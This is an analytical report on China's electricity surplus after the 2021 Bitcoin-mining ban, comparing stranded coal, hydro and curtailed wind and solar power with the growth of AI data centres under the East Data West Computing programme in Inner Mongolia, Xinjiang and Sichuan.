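When a customer leaves, a coal-fired power station can burn less coal and keep the fuel, which leaves it with spare capacity to generate more when needed. The 35 mining companies that Inner Mongolia closed in early 2021 used 5.2 TWh a year, which the South China Morning Post equates to 1.6 million tonnes of coal. Power companies could burn that coal later or sell it to another province, and they had good reason to do so because coal was so expensive in the autumn of 2021.

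Spare coal capacity is no longer scarce anywhere in China. Qin and Shearer put the national fleet at 1,263 GW in June 2026. The average plant ran at 46% of capacity in the first half of the year, equivalent to 1,998 hours at full power. Grid operators need some of the idle capacity for peaks and breakdowns, but the former mining load in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia was at most 5 GW, which would hardly change the total.

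The two regions have also built many new coal plants since the ban. They were among the leaders in new coal power in the first half of 2025, according to S&P Global (2025). Together with Qinghai, Gansu and Ningxia, they added about 57 GW of coal power between 2022 and mid-2026. A data centre that buys coal power in Xinjiang today could be using a plant built after the miners left.

Changes in these plants' output have differed by region. Myllyvirta and Qin (2026) report in *What drove China's historic drop in power-sector emissions?* that fossil-fuel generation in Inner Mongolia fell by about 26 TWh in 2025 as wind and solar grew. That one-year fall is five times the electricity the 35 mining companies had used. In Xinjiang, fossil-fuel generation rose, so demand from other customers there more than made up for any coal power that wind and solar displaced.

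Power stations that supply an industrial park directly are a possible exception. Such a station may have been built for particular factories and have little or no connection to the public grid. If a large tenant leaves, the station can sell to the other factories, but any capacity beyond their needs is stranded in the strict sense. Zhundong, where Xinjiang closed some of its largest mining farms, combines coal plants and factories in this way. The miners who reportedly shut down across Xinjiang after the June order had used 1.9 GW, which is a rough upper limit on the capacity that could have been stranded in the park. There is little public evidence of how much of that capacity depended on private connections or how quickly other factories took it up.

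Coal plants can also cause waste elsewhere on the grid. A running coal unit cannot go below a certain minimum output without shutting down, and restarting it is slow and expensive. Suppose a region uses 10 GW at night, including 1 GW for a mining farm. Its coal units must produce at least 5 GW in total, and its wind farms could produce 6 GW, so the grid has to curtail 1 GW of wind. If the mining farm closes, the coal units stay at their minimum and the grid curtails 2 GW. The extra unused power comes from wind, even if the miners' contract was with a coal plant.

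### The much larger surplus from wind and solar

Situations like this have become common because wind and solar have grown quickly. Xinjiang had 173 GW of wind and solar at the end of February 2026, or 63.6% of its generating capacity, according to Zhao, Huang and Yao (2026) in *以绿电驱动算力 以算力消纳绿电*. Yu, Norman and Huang (2026) surveyed wind farms and large solar plants and found another 241 GW planned or under construction in Xinjiang and 261 GW in Inner Mongolia.

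Official figures and independent estimates differ widely on how much solar and wind power is wasted. China's National Energy Administration reported that 8.6% of solar output and 9.1% of wind output went unused in the first half of 2026. Qin and Shearer estimate 26.1% for the two together, or 360 TWh. Howe and Varadhan (2026), who compare the two sets of figures for Reuters, note that the administration stopped publishing monthly data by province in March.

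Much of the difference comes from how curtailment is defined. The official rate counts only losses that the administration attributes to the power system. It leaves out some output lost because of market trading, the terms of a grid connection or other "special" causes. Myllyvirta instead uses the weather to estimate how much existing plants should have generated, then compares that with their actual output. Between 2022 and 2025, output per unit of capacity fell by 19% for solar and 10% for wind, although the weather improved slightly. Reported curtailment explained only a quarter of the fall.

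This method can count other problems as curtailment, such as new plants that are slow to reach full output. The estimates also come from a few connected analysts, since Myllyvirta is the lead analyst at one of the two groups behind Qin and Shearer's study. The true figure may therefore be below 26.1%, but it is higher than 9% because the official definition excludes some losses.

Either figure is far above what miners used. Spread over six months, 360 TWh is an average of 83 GW, or 13 times the 6.4 GW estimated for all Chinese Bitcoin mining in April 2021. The official rates imply a loss of about 100 TWh, or 23 GW, more than three times the mining estimate.

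The waste is greatest in the regions where miners once used coal. Qin and Shearer estimate losses of around 15–30% in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang and three of their neighbours over the twelve months to June 2026, compared with less than 3% in four eastern provinces. Yu and colleagues report lower official rates for 2025, of 10–17% for solar in Xinjiang, Qinghai and Gansu and 4–9% for wind across six northern and north-western regions.

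These rates give a rough estimate of how much electricity Xinjiang wastes. Its wind and solar plants produced 140.1 TWh in 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *In the first quarter, the new energy power generation in Xinjiang surpassed* (2026). If the grid rejected 15–30% of what they could have produced, 25–60 TWh was lost. Xinjiang's miners used about 20 TWh in their last year. Even a 10% loss would be 16 TWh, so Xinjiang now wastes about as much power as its miners used, and possibly three times as much.

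Wasted power exceeds the miners' total more easily in Inner Mongolia, where clean generation rose by about 51 TWh in 2025. If the plants behind that growth lost 15% of what they could have generated, they would have wasted another 9 TWh, well above the 5.2 TWh that the closed mining companies had used.

### Can export lines remove the surplus?

Xinjiang has five main corridors for sending power to the rest of China. The newest, from Hami to Chongqing in the south-west, opened in June 2025. It carried 25.1 TWh in its first year, according to Seetao's *25.1 billion kWh of green electricity illuminates the mountain city* (2026). That is an average of 2.9 GW, and more than Xinjiang's miners used in a year.

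The line came with 14.2 GW of linked power plants, so it has not simply taken over the old surplus. Not all of its electricity is green, although Seetao's title implies that it is. Wind and solar make up over 70% of the linked capacity, but their share of the electricity may be smaller because a coal plant can run for many more hours a year than a solar farm. Across China's ultra-high-voltage direct-current lines, wind and solar supply about a fifth of the electricity and coal supplies 42%, according to Yu and colleagues.

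Grid companies are adding more lines, but not enough for the planned wind and solar bases. Yu and colleagues calculate that the bases will need about 27 dedicated lines by 2030 to deliver their intended power. Between 2021 and 2025, grid companies completed or began only six. State Grid has announced 15 more, but the national energy plan raises west-to-east capacity by only 80 GW, or about ten lines, and some of that is for hydropower.

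Zheng (2026), in *Xinjiang seen as cornerstone of renewables strategy*, quotes some Chinese experts who think Xinjiang has already solved the problem. They cite a 230% rise in the region's green electricity consumption in 2025, to 43.4 TWh, but certificates made up 40.3 TWh of that. A company can buy a certificate to claim green power without changing the electricity that the grid carries, so the increase is weak evidence that the grid has more capacity.

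Myllyvirta blames the way companies run the system more than a lack of transmission lines. Coal plants sell most of their output under long contracts at fixed prices, so they have little reason to cut output when wind and solar power is available. In 2026, the rules require them to sign annual contracts for 60–70% of the previous year's output. Trade between provinces also relies mainly on annual contracts, so a windy afternoon in Xinjiang may not lead to extra exports. In a model of the power system in 2023, flexible operation removed almost all the waste of wind and solar power.

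The cause of the surplus affects how long it will last, which matters to anyone planning to use it. If contracts are the main obstacle, new rules could shrink the surplus within a year or two, and a data centre that had counted on almost free electricity would have to compete for it. If the obstacle is a shortage of power lines, the surplus will probably last until at least 2030. Howe and Varadhan report that Yuan Ren of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects the pressure to continue through the rest of the decade. So far, power plants have been built faster than lines have been added or the market reformed, which makes the longer estimate more likely.

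The government also wants more factories and data centres to use power where it is generated. New rules let a wind or solar plant supply a user through a dedicated line without a power-business licence if the plant's size matches the user's demand. Officials had approved 99 such projects by the end of April 2026, according to *1360 号文与我国新能源消纳政策的系统性升级* (Li, 2026). Companies in the north can now apply for a legal wind or solar version of much the same arrangement that Yunnan was shutting down in 2021, when it closed private lines between dams and miners.

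### How much of the 2021 surplus is left

Any estimate of the stranded power in Sichuan and Yunnan depends on how many miners used private wires and how many of their suppliers found new customers. If half of Sichuan's 3.4 GW peak came over private wires, and half of those suppliers never found another buyer, about 0.9 GW would be stranded in a normal wet season. In Yunnan, where officials found 246 stations supplying miners, all the mining load may have been on private wires. If half of that load was never replaced, 0.2 to 0.6 GW would be stranded. Both estimates are probably high because they don't account for stations that regulators have suspended.

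| Province | Mining load before the ban | Still stranded in 2026 | Wind and solar surplus in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sichuan | About 3.4 GW at the 2020 peak | Up to about 0.9 GW in the wet season; almost none in the dry season | Not among the largest; hydropower still dominates |
| Yunnan | 0.4–1.2 GW in the wet season | Up to 0.2–0.6 GW in the wet season; almost none in the dry season | Not among the largest; hydropower still dominates |
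| Xinjiang | 3.0–4.1 GW in April 2021 | Less than 1.9 GW of coal capacity, and only at plants with weak grid connections | About 25–60 TWh a year, an average of 3–7 GW |
| Inner Mongolia | 0.6–0.9 GW before the closures | None distinguishable from other spare coal capacity | Around 15–30% of potential output |

Wind and solar power vary widely around their averages. Most wasted solar power is generated around midday, and solar farms produce none at night, so a user that runs around the clock also needs batteries or a coal plant. A stranded dam in Sichuan can supply the same load day and night for weeks, as long as there is enough rain.

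## Comparing the mining regions with the East Data West Computing programme

East Data West Computing is China's national programme to move data-centre work from the crowded coast to inland regions with cheap power and land. It took shape around the time of the mining ban, but the two affected only some of the same places. Inner Mongolia had about 12% of Chinese mining and now has one of the country's largest concentrations of AI data centres. Xinjiang had more than half of the mining but now has less than a tenth of Inner Mongolia's computing capacity. Yunnan is not on the programme's national map.

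### How the programme works

According to Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, the name "East Data West Computing" first appeared at the National Development and Reform Commission in March 2020, and a pilot began that September in Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu province. 劉 (2021), an analyst at Mizuho, dates the detailed plan's adoption to 24 May 2021 and its publication to 26 May. Construction formally began on 17 February 2022, with eight hubs and ten clusters. A hub is a region, and a cluster is the area within it where large data centres are meant to be built.

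The commission chose the hubs for their energy, industry, market demand and climate, according to its 2021 hub plan. Four have many users: Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao area and Chengdu–Chongqing. The other four, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, have plenty of renewable energy and a suitable climate. Their initial role was to handle work that can wait, such as background processing, offline analysis and backup. Training an AI model also suits a distant site, because no user is waiting for each step.

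Hub status brings investment, network links, pilot projects and help with energy quotas, the official limits on how much energy a region may use. By June 2024 the hubs had received 43.5 billion yuan in direct investment, which officials credited with drawing in more than 200 billion yuan overall. The hub plan encouraged data centres to buy power directly from generators and to build dedicated lines.

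In return, data centres have to meet targets for efficiency, clean power and use of capacity. Officials measure efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computers. A PUE of 1.2 means cooling and other overheads add 20% to the computers' electricity use. The 2022 approval for Chengdu–Chongqing, which 向 (2022) reported in Chongqing Daily, set a maximum PUE of 1.25 and required operators to fill at least 65% of their racks.

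The central government tightened these rules in its 2024 action plan for green data centres. By the end of 2025, data centres at the hubs were to have a PUE of no more than 1.2, and new ones were to get over 80% of their electricity from clean sources. At least 60% of the country's new computing capacity was to be in hub regions. Operators can meet the clean-power target with direct connections or by buying certificates, according to *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*, a Bloomberg report in The Star. A site that relies on certificates may still run largely on coal.

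BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's research arm, also reports that large projects now need national approval before construction can begin, so the central government should know about any large commercial site before work on it starts.

### Where the hubs and the mining provinces overlap

Chinese officials usually count AI computing in petaflops, or quadrillions of calculations per second, and often leave out the numerical precision, which makes conversion to chips uncertain. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1 petaflops at 16-bit precision and 2 at 8-bit, so a given total represents twice as many H100s if officials measured it at 16-bit rather than 8-bit. The figures in the table are best read as orders of magnitude.

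| Province | Share of Chinese mining | Place in the programme, late 2026 | Main locations for large data centres | Reported computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | 12% in April 2020 | Hub from the start | Horinger (Hohhot) and Jining (Ulanqab) | 363,000 petaflops, August 2026 |
| Sichuan | 15% in April 2020; 61% at that year's wet-season peak | Shares the Chengdu–Chongqing hub | Tianfu cluster, in and around Chengdu | About 15,000 petaflops, 2024 |
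| Xinjiang | 55% in April 2020; 10% at the wet-season peak | Not a hub, but receives the same policies | Urumqi, Changji, Karamay and Hami | Nearly 30,000 petaflops, June 2026 |
| Yunnan | 8% in April 2020 | Not a hub | No national cluster | No comparable figure |

Comparing mining regions and data-centre clusters by province can be misleading, as in Sichuan. The starting zone of the province's Tianfu cluster consists of Shuangliu, Pidu and Jianyang, all part of Chengdu, the provincial capital. None of the 26 mining projects that the province closed in June 2021 was there. A data centre in Chengdu can use hydropower from the provincial grid, but it cannot use the output of a dam that has no way to send its power out of its valley.

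In Inner Mongolia, a 2024 notice from the regional government defines the cluster as the Horinger New Area, near Hohhot, and the Jining big-data park in Ulanqab. New data centres with the equivalent of 3,000 or more standard racks should in principle go there, and those built elsewhere lose government support. At 2.5 kilowatts per rack, the threshold is 7.5 megawatts (MW). The 35 mining companies that the region closed in 2021 had used an average of 17 MW each. A data centre outside the two parks that took over the full power supply of such a company would therefore normally be too big to qualify for support.

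Yunnan is not one of the plan's eight original hubs, so the plan calls for it to build data centres of moderate size for local needs. The plan allowed for more hubs later, but the state broadcaster CCTV still listed the same eight on 28 October 2026. CCTV associates plentiful hydropower with the hub in Guizhou, Yunnan's neighbour.

### Xinjiang's route through Chongqing

Xinjiang joined the programme as a supplier of computing to an existing hub, rather than as a hub itself. In June 2024 a delegation from Chongqing, the city that shares a hub with Sichuan, visited Yiwu county in Hami, in eastern Xinjiang. The two sides were already building the power line from Hami to Chongqing. Chongqing's officials suggested sending computing as well, according to *三张“金名片” 渝疆协作“新支点”①丨16.2毫秒的跨越 “疆算入渝”打通算力大动脉* (2026), a report by the Chongqing news site 华龙网. Two months later the National Data Administration,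 which coordinates the programme, made the proposal an official task. The two regional governments signed an agreement with China Mobile and Alibaba Cloud in April 2025, and the first 2,048 chips were running that June.

Under this arrangement, Xinjiang trains models and Chongqing runs the finished ones close to their users. Data takes 16.2 milliseconds to travel the 3,100 kilometres between them one way. Light in glass fibre takes about 15.5 milliseconds to cover that distance, so better equipment could hardly shorten the delay. A delay of a few hundredths of a second does not matter for a training job that runs for days. Capacity matters more. The dedicated line carries 100 gigabits a second, so at full speed it would move a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, in about 22 hours.

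Zheng (2026) reports in *Xinjiang and Chongqing Strengthen Strategic Energy and Computing Links Across China* that the carmakers Changan and Qingling have moved some of their training for self-driving systems to Xinjiang. Officials said the move cut a training run from about 30 days to 24 hours and reduced development costs by more than half. Cheap electricity cannot make a chip faster, so the time saved must come from using more or better chips. Location more plausibly explains the cost saving. A manager at China Mobile's Chongqing data centre said that wind and solar power cost half as much in Xinjiang as in Chongqing, and that customers save 30% overall.

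Chongqing's June 2026 plan aims to raise the AI computing that the city can assign to users from 30,000 petaflops in 2025 to 50,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2027. An earlier draft, 重庆市大数据发展局's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, aimed for 110,000 in 2027. Zheng gives a further target of 150,000 by 2030. The June 2026 plan also calls for clusters of at least 10,000 chips at the Xinjiang base.

These totals include capacity outside Xinjiang. In 2025 about 20,000 of the 30,000 petaflops came from outside Chongqing, including from centres in Sichuan and Gansu. The Xinjiang scheme had supplied a little over 10,000. The plan does not divide its 2027 target by region, so the amount in Xinjiang could vary widely even if Chongqing reaches the target.

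Xinjiang Daily reported in June 2026 that the central government had chosen Xinjiang for a pilot that coordinates computing with electricity supply, and that the region now receives the same policies as the eight hubs. Its target is 60,000 petaflops by the end of the year. According to the National Bureau of Statistics' newspaper, it had nearly 30,000 at the end of June, divided among clusters in Urumqi, Changji, Karamay and Hami. By late November the Hami zone alone had 21,500 in operation. Zhang Yingchun, a senior official in the regional government, told Beijing News in August that Xinjiang also planned clusters of 100,000 chips.

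State bodies were building data centres in Xinjiang before the region gained these privileges. Hanso counts 37 under the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that runs farms, companies and whole cities in the region, and another ten under construction. The count is weak evidence of AI computing, because a data centre can be a single hall of ordinary servers, but it does show that the list of national hubs is a poor guide to where Chinese authorities build.

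A China Unicom data centre in Changji city is in the same prefecture as Zhundong, where officials closed some of the country's largest mining farms. The data centre will have a new 100 MW solar farm and its own new power line, according to Economic Information Daily. Its location is therefore only weak evidence that it will reuse power left behind by the miners.

### The build-out at Ulanqab and Hohhot

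Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). Almost nine-tenths of it is in the two official locations. Ulanqab has 172,000 petaflops and the Horinger New Area has 150,000, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. AI computing makes up at least 95% of the capacity at each.

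Inner Mongolia has twelve times as much computing as Xinjiang, and distance explains this better than price does. Electricity costs as little as 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Ulanqab and about 0.36 in Hohhot. Prices in Xinjiang are similar, with the best offers at 0.31. Ulanqab is about 350 kilometres from Beijing, and data gets there in under 5 milliseconds, so a company can train a model in Ulanqab and then use the same chips to serve customers in the capital. Outside air in Ulanqab can also cool the machines for nearly ten months of the year.

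All these prices are close to the 0.32 yuan that miners paid one small dam in Sichuan before the ban. AI companies can usually afford to pay more than miners could, because electricity is a smaller share of their total costs once chips are included. But it still dominates their running costs. China Mobile's computing centre in Hohhot spent about 290 million yuan on electricity in 2025, more than 70% of its operating expenses. At 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that buys about 0.8 terawatt-hours (TWh), an average of 92 MW, which is more than five times the power used by the average mining company that Inner Mongolia closed.

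Ulanqab's data centres used 4.3 TWh in 2025, an average of 0.5 gigawatts (GW), and local officials expect them to use 9 TWh in 2026, an average of 1.0 GW. The 35 closed crypto-mining companies had used 5.2 TWh a year. In 2026, this one city's data centres will probably use more electricity than Inner Mongolia's whole crypto-mining industry did in a year before the closures.

Ulanqab's high-tech zone has 22 computing projects under construction, with nearly 30,000 workers. Apple, Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance, Kuaishou and VNET have a presence in the city. The operators around Hohhot are more often state-owned telecom companies and banks, although the 186 billion yuan of projects signed there in August 2026 also involve ByteDance's cloud business and the chip designer Cambricon.

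The biggest announced project is the Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab, which the renewable-energy company Envision opened on 6 August 2026. Its planned capacity is 2 GW, with room for a million AI chips. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) describes the campus as completed and in operation. The Next Web more cautiously treats the 2 GW as a plan, since Envision has not disclosed how much power the site draws, which chips it uses or who its customers are. The opening does not show that a million chips have been installed.

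DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, reportedly wants to add another 1 GW in the same city. The evidence is a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and a DeepSeek job advertisement for a data-centre engineer in Ulanqab. By September, Bloomberg was reporting that DeepSeek and a rival, Z.AI, were already building sites of a gigawatt or more in the area.

If the Envision and DeepSeek projects both ran at full load all year, they would use about 26 TWh, five times what the closed mining companies used. Ulanqab's planners say the surrounding land could take another 10 GW of wind and solar, which would generate a little over 30 TWh a year. The two projects could use most of that, but would still need power from elsewhere on calm nights.

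### Half-empty data centres

Many of the programme's early data centres had few customers. In May 2025 the Beijing Information and Telecommunication Association put rack use at 34–41% in the western clusters of Gui'an in Guizhou, Qingyang in Gansu and Zhongwei in Ningxia, compared with an official national target of 60%. None of these clusters is in the four main mining provinces.

Hanso collects several explanations. Local officials wanted subsidies and investment, and some struggling property investors saw data centres as a place to put their money. Network costs also cancelled out much of the saving on electricity. A private one-gigabit-per-second line cost about 160,000 yuan a month, which could be three-quarters of a job's total cost. Some lines took long detours, with data from Qingyang travelling west to Lanzhou before heading east. Some centres had the wrong equipment, such as ordinary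 processors for work that needed AI chips. Analysts joked that the programme should be called East Data West Storage, because many centres ended up storing data.

The rack figures measure how much of the space holds equipment, not how heavily that equipment is used. A rack full of obsolete chips therefore counts as used. Empty racks may already have power and cooling ready for a new tenant. An empty data hall would be much easier to turn into an AI cluster than a mining shed would, because it already has fibre and a lawful power supply.

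Governments responded by making it harder to build without customers. Under the 2024 action plan, cities were not to plan new clusters or large data centres if fewer than half the racks in their existing ones were in use. Zhongwei now pays its incentives only once a developer has found a client and installed the equipment. The requirement for national approval has the same purpose.

Demand has also risen. Chinese AI services processed about 100 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day in early 2024 and 140 trillion a day in March 2026, according to official figures. CCTV now says Qingyang, one of the three half-empty clusters, processes more than a quarter of the tokens for China's "independent" large models, a category it does not define. The expected doubling of electricity use in Ulanqab is stronger evidence of demand, because idle chips draw much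 less power than busy ones.

None of this proves that the data halls that were empty in 2025 have since filled up. New AI chips need far more power per rack than the servers those halls were built for, so companies may prefer to build new ones nearby. BloombergNEF still sees a risk of overcapacity. More than half of China's planned data-centre projects are now in the north and north-west, where local governments have the same reasons to overbuild as before.

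### Whether planners were counting on the miners' power

The East Data West Computing programme predates the mining ban. It had a name and a pilot in 2020, when miners were still welcome in Sichuan's hydropower zones, and the hub plan carries out guidance from that year. The commission adopted the hub plan only three days after Vice-Premier Liu He called for action against mining, but given this history, the timing is weak evidence that China closed the mines to free up electricity for data centres.

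Some of the sites are older still. According to sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*, China Telecom began work on a data centre in Horinger in 2011, and Inner Mongolia adopted a big-data strategy in 2016. Guizhou had started in 2013. The programme gave these places national status and more money, but it did not depend on miners leaving. In Ulanqab, a VNET executive who scouted the company's site in 2022 remembers it as desolate, which suggests it was not a recently closed mining farm.

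The hub plan does not mention mining or the electricity and buildings it used. It justifies the inland hubs by their renewable energy and climate. China Daily's *Computing hubs to boost digital strides* (2021) reports that, on the day the plan was published, Shen Zhulin of the commission named blockchain, the type of shared record on which Bitcoin runs, among the technologies that data centres would support. Officials thus separated the technology from mining. The 2024 action plan mentions mining only as an abuse of data centres that inspectors should continue to punish.

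Silence in a public document is limited evidence, since planners may have had reasons they did not publish. The choice of hubs is stronger evidence that reusing the miners' power was not the aim. If it had been, Xinjiang would have been the obvious first choice and the mountains of Sichuan the second. The commission left out Xinjiang and put Sichuan's cluster in Chengdu. It chose Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, although all the provinces outside the four main mining regions together had only about a tenth of Chinese mining.

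Bitcoin mining in China also used much less electricity than data centres are expected to add. BloombergNEF expects the electricity demand of China's data centres to rise by 151% to 329 TWh in 2030, an increase of nearly 200 TWh. In April 2021, all Bitcoin mining in China was using electricity at a rate of about 56 TWh a year. Even if all of that electricity had been available in the right place, it would have covered little more than a quarter of the growth.

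A common cause explains the overlap better. Miners and data-centre companies both want cheap electricity, cool air and inexpensive land, and neither needs to be near most of its customers. When the programme began in 2022, the official Sun Wei said that it would help the west use its green energy close to where it was generated, according to China Daily. Sichuan's officials had invited miners into their hydropower zones for the same reason. Data centres also need fast fibre, whereas miners need only a modest internet connection, so miners could set up in remote valleys while the hubs stayed close to cities and trunk lines.

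The ban may still have helped data centres indirectly, through energy quotas. Closing the mines brought Inner Mongolia closer to its energy target, which gave it room to approve another large user. The hub plan also included a promise of help with quotas for projects inside the clusters. However, no published document shows officials passing the miners' allowance to data centres, and in March 2021 the region promised to limit data-centre construction as well.

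## Checking whether mining sites became AI data centres

Searches in English and Chinese found no documented case of a Chinese mining farm becoming an AI data centre. The closest match among the known sites is a planned computing park about 170 kilometres from a former mining centre in the same prefecture. Unreported conversions are possible, especially in Sichuan, where what happened to most mining sites afterwards is unknown.

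### A scale of evidence for reuse

Some kinds of link between a new data centre and an old mining farm are much better evidence than others. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest.

| Link | What it would show | Closest case found |
|---|---|---|
| Same building | AI servers stand in a hall that once held mining machines | None |
| Same substation | The data centre gets its power through transformers and lines that served miners | None |
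| Same power station | A plant that supplied miners directly now supplies the data centre | None |
| Same industrial park | The data centre shares a local grid and perhaps suppliers with the old farm | Zhundong, but only a coal mine's own data centre |
| Same prefecture | Miners and data-centre companies both found the area attractive | Changji City |

A shared power station counts as evidence of reuse only if it supplies its customers locally. Big dams in Sichuan send electricity as far as Shanghai, so a data centre in Shanghai could share a dam with a former mining farm without reusing anything. Two sites in the same industrial park may also be far apart, since the Zhundong park is larger than Montenegro.

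Opening dates and power supplies help to rule cases out. A data centre that opened before June 2021 cannot have replaced a mining farm that closed that month, though it may have expanded into the farm's site later. A data centre with a new power line and its own solar farm has little need for the miners' power connection.

### Zhundong and Changji City

Zhundong, in Changji prefecture, had some of China's largest mining farms until the order of 9 June 2021. On 16 January 2026 the data-centre company Centrin Data (also translated as Zhongjin Data or CICC Data) signed an agreement with Changji City for a 31.4-billion-yuan computing park, according to Seetao's *Xinjiang Changji signs a large zero carbon computing power order* (2026). The park's planned capacity is 1.44 gigawatts (GW), about three-quarters of the load that miners across Xinjiang reportedly switched off after the 2021 order.

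Changji City is easy to confuse with the Zhundong park because the city shares its name with the prefecture that contains them both. The city is at about 44.0° N, 87.3° E. Wucaiwan, a settlement in the west of the park, is at about 44.8° N, 89.1° E, roughly 170 kilometres from the city in a straight line.

The first phase, with 360 megawatts (MW) of IT power, will be in an information-industry park in the city. Centrin plans to build the rest elsewhere in Changji, so a later phase could be closer to the old farms. For now, the two sites have only their location in Changji in common, and the prefecture is larger than the Netherlands. The power supply also makes reuse less likely. Centrin signed a separate agreement with the city and a local state investor for wind and solar power, whereas Zhundong's power stations burn coal. Seetao's *Gobi "Number Peak" Xinjiang Zero Carbon Computing Power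 Base Landing* (2026) calls the January deal a framework agreement, so the plans may still change.

There is little sign of AI computing in Zhundong. 于 (2026) surveyed Xinjiang's industrial parks for Xinjiang Daily and listed computing clusters in several other places, but covered Zhundong mainly for its driverless coal trucks. The article also described a cloud data centre installed by the owner of Dajing No. 2, a coal mine in Zhundong. The data centre is one of 65 systems, costing 330 million yuan in total, that help staff run the mine remotely. It is in the same industrial park as the old crypto farms but has no apparent connection with them. One newspaper article can't rule out other data centres in Zhundong, especially secret ones.

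### Yiwu and the 115,000 Nvidia chips

The best-known computing site in Xinjiang is in Yiwu county, in Hami, the region's easternmost prefecture. Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* drew foreign attention to it in 2025. Reporters found from investment approvals, tender documents and company filings that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about three dozen data centres in the western deserts. The United States does not allow companies to sell these chips to China without a licence.

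RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that local governments in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024. By June 2025, at least seven were under construction or had won contracts to supply AI computing. About 70% of the planned capacity was in one compound. RCR Wireless suggested this might be a computing centre in Urumqi, but The Decoder's *Bloomberg: China's AI expansion in Xinjiang relies on Nvidia chips* places it near Yiwu. Bloomberg had asked eight operators there for interviews, without success.

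If the chips were distributed in proportion to capacity, the Yiwu compound would have about 80,000 of them. At roughly 1.3 kW per chip, including its share of the server's power, they would need a little over 100 MW. Individual projects were much smaller. For example, the energy company Nyocor planned a first phase of 250 servers, or about 2,000 chips, to lease to the AI firm Infinigence.

The investigation documented construction and plans to buy chips, but it did not establish that the chips were in China. The filings did not explain how the companies would get them, and Bloomberg found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 restricted chips or could do so. US officials estimated that about 25,000 were already in the country, but Bloomberg found no evidence that these had gone to central sites. People familiar with US smuggling investigations had not previously heard of the Xinjiang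 projects and knew of no smuggling network that could supply them.

By the end of January 2026, the Yiwu zone had 17 computing companies and 7,500 petaflops in use, with another 14,500 being connected, according to 于. The total of 22,000 is close to the 21,500 petaflops that officials reported in operation in Hami's zone in late November. Those 21,500 petaflops are equivalent to between 11,000 and 21,500 H100s, depending on the precision officials used, or 13–27% of the 80,000 planned.

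All of this capacity could come from chips not made by Nvidia. Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) reports that operators in the north-west now use Huawei and other Chinese chips on a large scale. The local plan is smaller than the filings implied. Yiwu's main building, which covers 35,000 square metres, has a planned capacity of just over 60,000 petaflops, equivalent to 30,000 to 60,000 H100s.

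Published accounts of the Yiwu site do not connect it with crypto mining. The county was known for coal and coal chemicals, and the zone is a new development of 1,400 mu (93 hectares). Since Zhundong is in a different prefecture, Yiwu fails even the weakest test on the scale.

The case is still useful for judging how a company might build a cluster without much foreign notice. The Yiwu developers built on new land rather than reusing an old mining site. They left public filings, yet people close to the US investigations apparently learned of the project from journalists.

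### Toli and Karamay

Toli county, in north-west Xinjiang, went from almost no computing to a sizeable cluster in two years. In early 2026 its park had 22 computing companies and 12,500 petaflops running. Officials expected 30,000 petaflops by the end of the year and had registered projects totalling 75,000. Seetao's *Xinjiang Tacheng Intelligent Computing Center starts construction* (2026) reports that work began on 19 January on one of these projects, which would provide 16,000 petaflops and cost about 2.2 billion yuan. Local officials attribute the growth to wind and solar power, cool weather and cheap land.

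Karamay, an oil city nearby, has a cloud-computing park that dates from 2012, nine years before the mining ban. The park was the first in Xinjiang to pass 10,000 petaflops and had more than 20,000 by the end of 2025. *China Taps Northwestern Energy Hub to Power AI Demand in Shanghai* (Yang, 2026) describes how the park's data centres serve customers on the east coast. Miners played no part in the park's origins, but it could in principle have taken over power or buildings from them after 2021.

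No documented mining farm links either place to the miners, so both fall below the scale. Their capacity figures also call for caution, because Toli, Yiwu and Karamay together claimed about 40,000 petaflops in use in early 2026, more than the official June total of nearly 30,000 for all of Xinjiang. The local figures may be higher because officials count ordinary servers or use a lower numerical precision.

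### What became of the Sichuan sites

Sichuan should be the easiest province to check because its government named 26 projects when it ordered closures in June 2021. However, China Daily described these as suspected mines that officials would close if they confirmed the suspicion. Feng and Borak reported that most of the companies called themselves technology or big-data firms, so a "big data centre" in a Sichuan document from 2020 may have been a Bitcoin farm. The same name in a later document would not prove that the site had switched to AI.

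The machines were removed quickly. Photographs published by Caixin (2021) show staff leaving a mining centre in Sichuan on 19 June, a guard burning surplus packaging on 20 June and villagers loading machines onto a truck on 21 June. According to the captions, most of the province's mining centres stood near high-voltage substations or next to hydropower plants. These substations and plants could not be moved, and they would have been the most useful things for a new tenant.

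The best-documented sites belonged to Loto Interactive, a former online lottery business listed in Hong Kong, which had to publish what happened to them. It operated three centres in Sichuan, covering over 18,000 square metres in total and with room for 225,000 machines, according to Loto Interactive's *Interim Results for the Six-Month Period Ended 30 June 2021* (2021). Executives had told investors that the company had 400 MW of capacity in the province, according to The Block's *Sichuan’s bitcoin miner shutdown could dash Hong Kong-listed firm's revenues by 97%* (2021). That would be almost an eighth of the 2020 peak load of all Sichuan's miners.

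Actual power use was probably much lower. Two of the centres earned HK$392 million in 2020 by hosting other people's machines. If they had spent all of it on electricity at 0.32 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the price one small Sichuan dam charged miners, they would have bought about 1.1 terawatt-hours, an average draw of roughly 125 MW.

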